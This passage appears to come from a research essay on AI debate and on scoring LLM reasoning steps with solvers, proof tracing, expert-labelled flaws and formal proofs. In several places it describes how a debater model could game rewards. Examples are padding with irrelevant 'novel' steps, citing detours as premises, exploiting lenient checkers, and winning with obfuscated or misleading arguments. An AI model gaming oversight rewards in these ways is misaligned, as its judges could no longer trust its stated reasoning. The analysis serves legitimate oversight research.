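where *B* is 0.60*a* plus up to 0.25 for correct formatting and parseable output. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.60, while a correct answer in the right format earns at least 0.70. The model therefore never gains by giving up a correct answer for the sake of more steps.

Ali and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house and what they own. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

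| Reward | Puzzles solved | Steps when solved | Steps when failed | Valid steps when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 73.7% | 22.4 | 9.4 | 99% |
| No novelty reward | 61.4% | 35.2 | 49.1 | 98% |
| No novelty reward or contradiction penalty | 66.1% | 34.8 | 11.2 | 95% |

Without the novelty reward, successful solutions were more than 50% longer, yet almost all their steps were valid. A checker that measured only the share of valid steps would barely have detected the change. However, the extra length is not clear evidence of gaming, because the versions without the novelty reward did not reward valid steps either. A better test would compare rewarding every valid step with rewarding every novel one.

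In this scheme, the model writes its own formal version of the clues, and the solver checks the steps against that version. The program rejects clues that contradict each other or leave more than one solution, but the model can still misread a clue and reason validly from the mistake. A debate experiment on synthetic problems should avoid this by giving the solver the formulas from the program that generated each problem.

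Novel steps can still be irrelevant. Solving the Fae problem requires two conclusions: that Fae is a carnivore and that Fae is not herbivorous. The context also implies that Fae is a mammal, warm-blooded, a vertebrate, an animal and multicellular, and each of these five conclusions counts as novel when a debater first derives it. Bob could derive all five and then announce that Fae is herbivorous. Under Ali's formula he could score up to 0.60, although he has given no reason for his answer.

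*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) deals with irrelevant steps by tracing the proof backwards. Each step lists the earlier statements it depends on. The program follows these lists from the final conclusion back to the premises, and only the steps it reaches receive credit for a correct answer. In an argument that Fae is not herbivorous, the step about carnivores would receive this credit, but unneeded steps about vertebrates would not.

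A debater could try to get around this by citing the detour as extra support for the final step. In classical logic, adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid, so a solver would still accept the step. Zhang and colleagues also check whether each step correctly applies the rule it names, which may catch some of these citations. A researcher could remove the cited premises one at a time and withhold credit for any that the step does not need.

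Their reward has a separate part for validity, which applies to every step. The table shows the results on hard ProverQA problems when they removed either part of the reward.

| Model | Reward | Correct answers | Formally verified steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 44.9% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No validity check | 37.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No tracing of the proof | 41.4% | 44.2% |
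| Qwen3-8B | Full | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | No validity check | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | No tracing of the proof | 89.6% | 93.6% |

The weaker model lost more accuracy without the validity check, and the stronger one lost slightly more without the tracing. The differences for Qwen3-8B are small, but the pattern is plausible, since a model that already writes valid steps has more to gain from learning which ones matter. The two parts of the reward changed Qwen2.5-7B in partly opposite directions, especially in its last layers, so training for valid steps does not automatically train a model to support its answer.

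Rewarding brevity in a debate, which may seem simpler than tracing dependencies, would encourage debaters to skip steps, and skipped steps are harder for a judge to check. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) also reports no obvious improvement from rewards based on the structure of Lean proofs, including the number of steps.

### What synthetic problems leave out

Problems that a checker can settle don't need a judge, so the point of training debaters on them would be to teach habits that carry over to questions without a checker. Some habits carry over between logic datasets. After Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on ProverQA, its share of verified steps rose from 64.5% to 82.6% on FOLIO, which uses rules of inference absent from the training problems, and from 77.1% to 97.6% on ProofWriter.

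FOLIO and ProofWriter are still logic problems with stated premises. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks like these leave out ambiguity, unstated background knowledge and meanings that depend on the situation. Ordinary arguments differ from the Fae problem in at least four ways:

| Fae problem | Ordinary arguments |
|---|---|
| The proof has two inferences. | Arguments may need dozens. |
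| A few rules of deduction are enough. | People also argue from samples, analogies and testimony. |
| The context states every premise. | Debaters bring in outside facts, which opponents may dispute. |
| Each word has one meaning. | The meaning of a word may be what the debaters disagree about. |

The second difference affects even very short arguments. "Most cats avoid water, so Fae probably does too" is a reasonable inference, but its conclusion could be false even if its premise is true. A checker for deductive logic would either mark it invalid or fail to translate it. A debater who reasoned carefully from statistics would then score worse than one who claimed that all cats avoid water.

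### Longer proofs

Researchers can study length using only synthetic problems. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated problems in which a model must choose the next step of a proof. In one, Fae is "inesam", and the goal is to prove that Fae is "detmi". Anyone who is inesam is both "appddi" and "imuack", so there are two possible next steps. Looking one step further shows that only imuack leads to detmi.

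The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, which is how far ahead a model has to search before it can tell which step is right. The lookahead is 2 in this example. Their problems had lookaheads of up to 800 and between 2 and 16 possible next steps. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3 began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It settled near 50% with two possible steps and near 25% with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

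The number of steps alone does not explain these failures. In a related task, the models had to trace a path through a list of connections. They failed when the path was long enough, even if it had no branches, but were nearly always right when the list gave the connections in order. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning suggests that the failures come from overlooking connections. In 15 of 20 cases in which the model wrongly concluded that no path existed, it had missed a connection in the list and then continued correctly along the wrong branch.

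In a debate, an argument that went wrong like this could contain only valid steps, so a reward for valid steps would favour it. It would be a longer version of the argument that stops at "Fae is a mammal". A program can search these problems in time proportional to their size, so even at lengths where the models fail, it would detect that the argument never reaches its conclusion.

To test models on real proofs, Rameshkumar and colleagues took proofs from a mathematics collection, changed one line in each and asked models to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer. Noise in the collection may explain some of the fall, since models also reported errors in unaltered proofs. Half the proofs in the collection had more than about 16 lines and a quarter more than about 32, so even ordinary mathematical proofs are much longer than the one about Fae.

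These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones can handle longer proofs. But in the 2026 tests of true-or-false deductions described earlier, most models still became much less accurate beyond a depth of ten. Length is a particular problem for debate because an opponent has to find the flaw before the judge can check it. Debate researchers have long worried about obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can find.

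### Flaws marked by experts

Where no parser exists, people can mark the errors. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. They argue that research on debate and similar methods has paid too little attention to whether judges who reject a bad solution have found its error. A judge may reject a bad solution for a reason that will not help with the next problem.

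They therefore set two tasks. In the first, a model decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the second, it must identify the error, and another language model decides whether its explanation matches the expert's. Scoring both tasks would help explain why debate gets worse on harder questions, if it does. Judges may find the questions harder, or debaters may have begun to win with misleading arguments. Verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations, but researchers can use a record of the true flaws to check whether a debater's objections were genuine.

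The collection covers only part of what a step checker can measure. Its flawed solutions mostly contain errors that lead to a wrong answer, so they can't be used to test whether judges notice bad reasoning that leads to a right one. One set of programming examples comes closer to testing this, because each includes an argument that correctly classifies a program as working or faulty but gets the actual errors wrong. A judge scored only on the classification would not be penalized for accepting such an argument.

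For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label every step in 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Labelling the 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, people can build a test set but cannot check the large number of arguments a model produces in training.

The mathematicians labelled 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect. To count as correct, a step had to be both true and properly justified. Any step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as incorrect, so there were fewer than 780 separate mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half its steps right but wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72.

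Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 models as checkers. The table gives balanced accuracy, which for single steps is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of incorrect steps caught. A checker that accepted every step would score 50% in the first column.

| Checker | Judging each step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 52.5% |
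| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 52.4% |

The weaker checkers marked nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of incorrect ones. If used in training, it would have rewarded almost anything that looked like a proof. These models are more than a year old and current ones should do better, but anyone using a language model in place of a parser still needs to measure both rates first.

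### Right answers through nonsensical steps

The link between a bad step and a wrong answer is also weaker in ordinary mathematics problems. Elasky and colleagues saw models reach correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on new olympiad problems, and concluded that the written steps did not reflect how the models had found their answers. This was most obvious with the Qwen models.

This is a problem for debates in which the judge rules only on the final answer. A critic can find a real error in a step and convince the judge of it, but the answer may still be right. The critic then deserves to win the argument about the step but not the verdict. Kenton and colleagues' judge faced the same difficulty.

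Elasky and his co-authors propose grading mathematics with a rubric, a list of specific things that a solution must establish. Debaters could argue about one item at a time, and the judge could award or withhold credit for each. Flaws would then affect the verdict again, without anyone having to translate the whole solution into logic. But someone has to write a good rubric for each problem, and a solution that takes an unexpected route may not fit it.

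### Formal proofs and disputed premises

Programs can check more real work than they could a few years ago, because models have become much better at writing formal proofs. Chen and colleagues, who compared the two rewards on ProverQA, note that OpenAI's early system GPT-f proved 31% of the problems in miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematics problems, and that Delta-Prover solved 95.9% in 2025. Experts have traditionally needed years to write formal proofs about software. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years.

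If models can take over such work, debaters could write formal proofs for many arguments about programs, mathematics and engineering calculations. A debater who claims that a program never crashes could submit a proof, and the judge would not have to follow its details.

The judge would still have to decide whether the proof supports the debater's claim. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a software library cannot crash with a memory error if they run a single thread and their input stays below a set size. A debater could cite it to argue that the library is safe. An opponent could accept every line of the proof and answer that real programs use several threads, receive larger inputs or fail in other ways.

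Such disagreements are often about what a word means. A debater might argue that a regulator has approved a drug as safe, that a safe drug has no serious side effects, and that this drug therefore has none. In the first claim, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks, and in the second it means that there are no serious risks. The argument passes if the translator uses one predicate for both meanings and fails if it uses two, and the solver cannot determine which translation is fair.

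Many other disputes are about whether a premise is true, or whether people should accept it. In the debate about junk food in schools, a checker can establish that a ban follows from the premises that junk food causes health problems and that schools should ban anything that does. It can also report that the speaker never stated the second premise, which gives the opponent something specific to attack. Deciding whether the first premise is true takes medical evidence, and whether to accept the second is a question of values.
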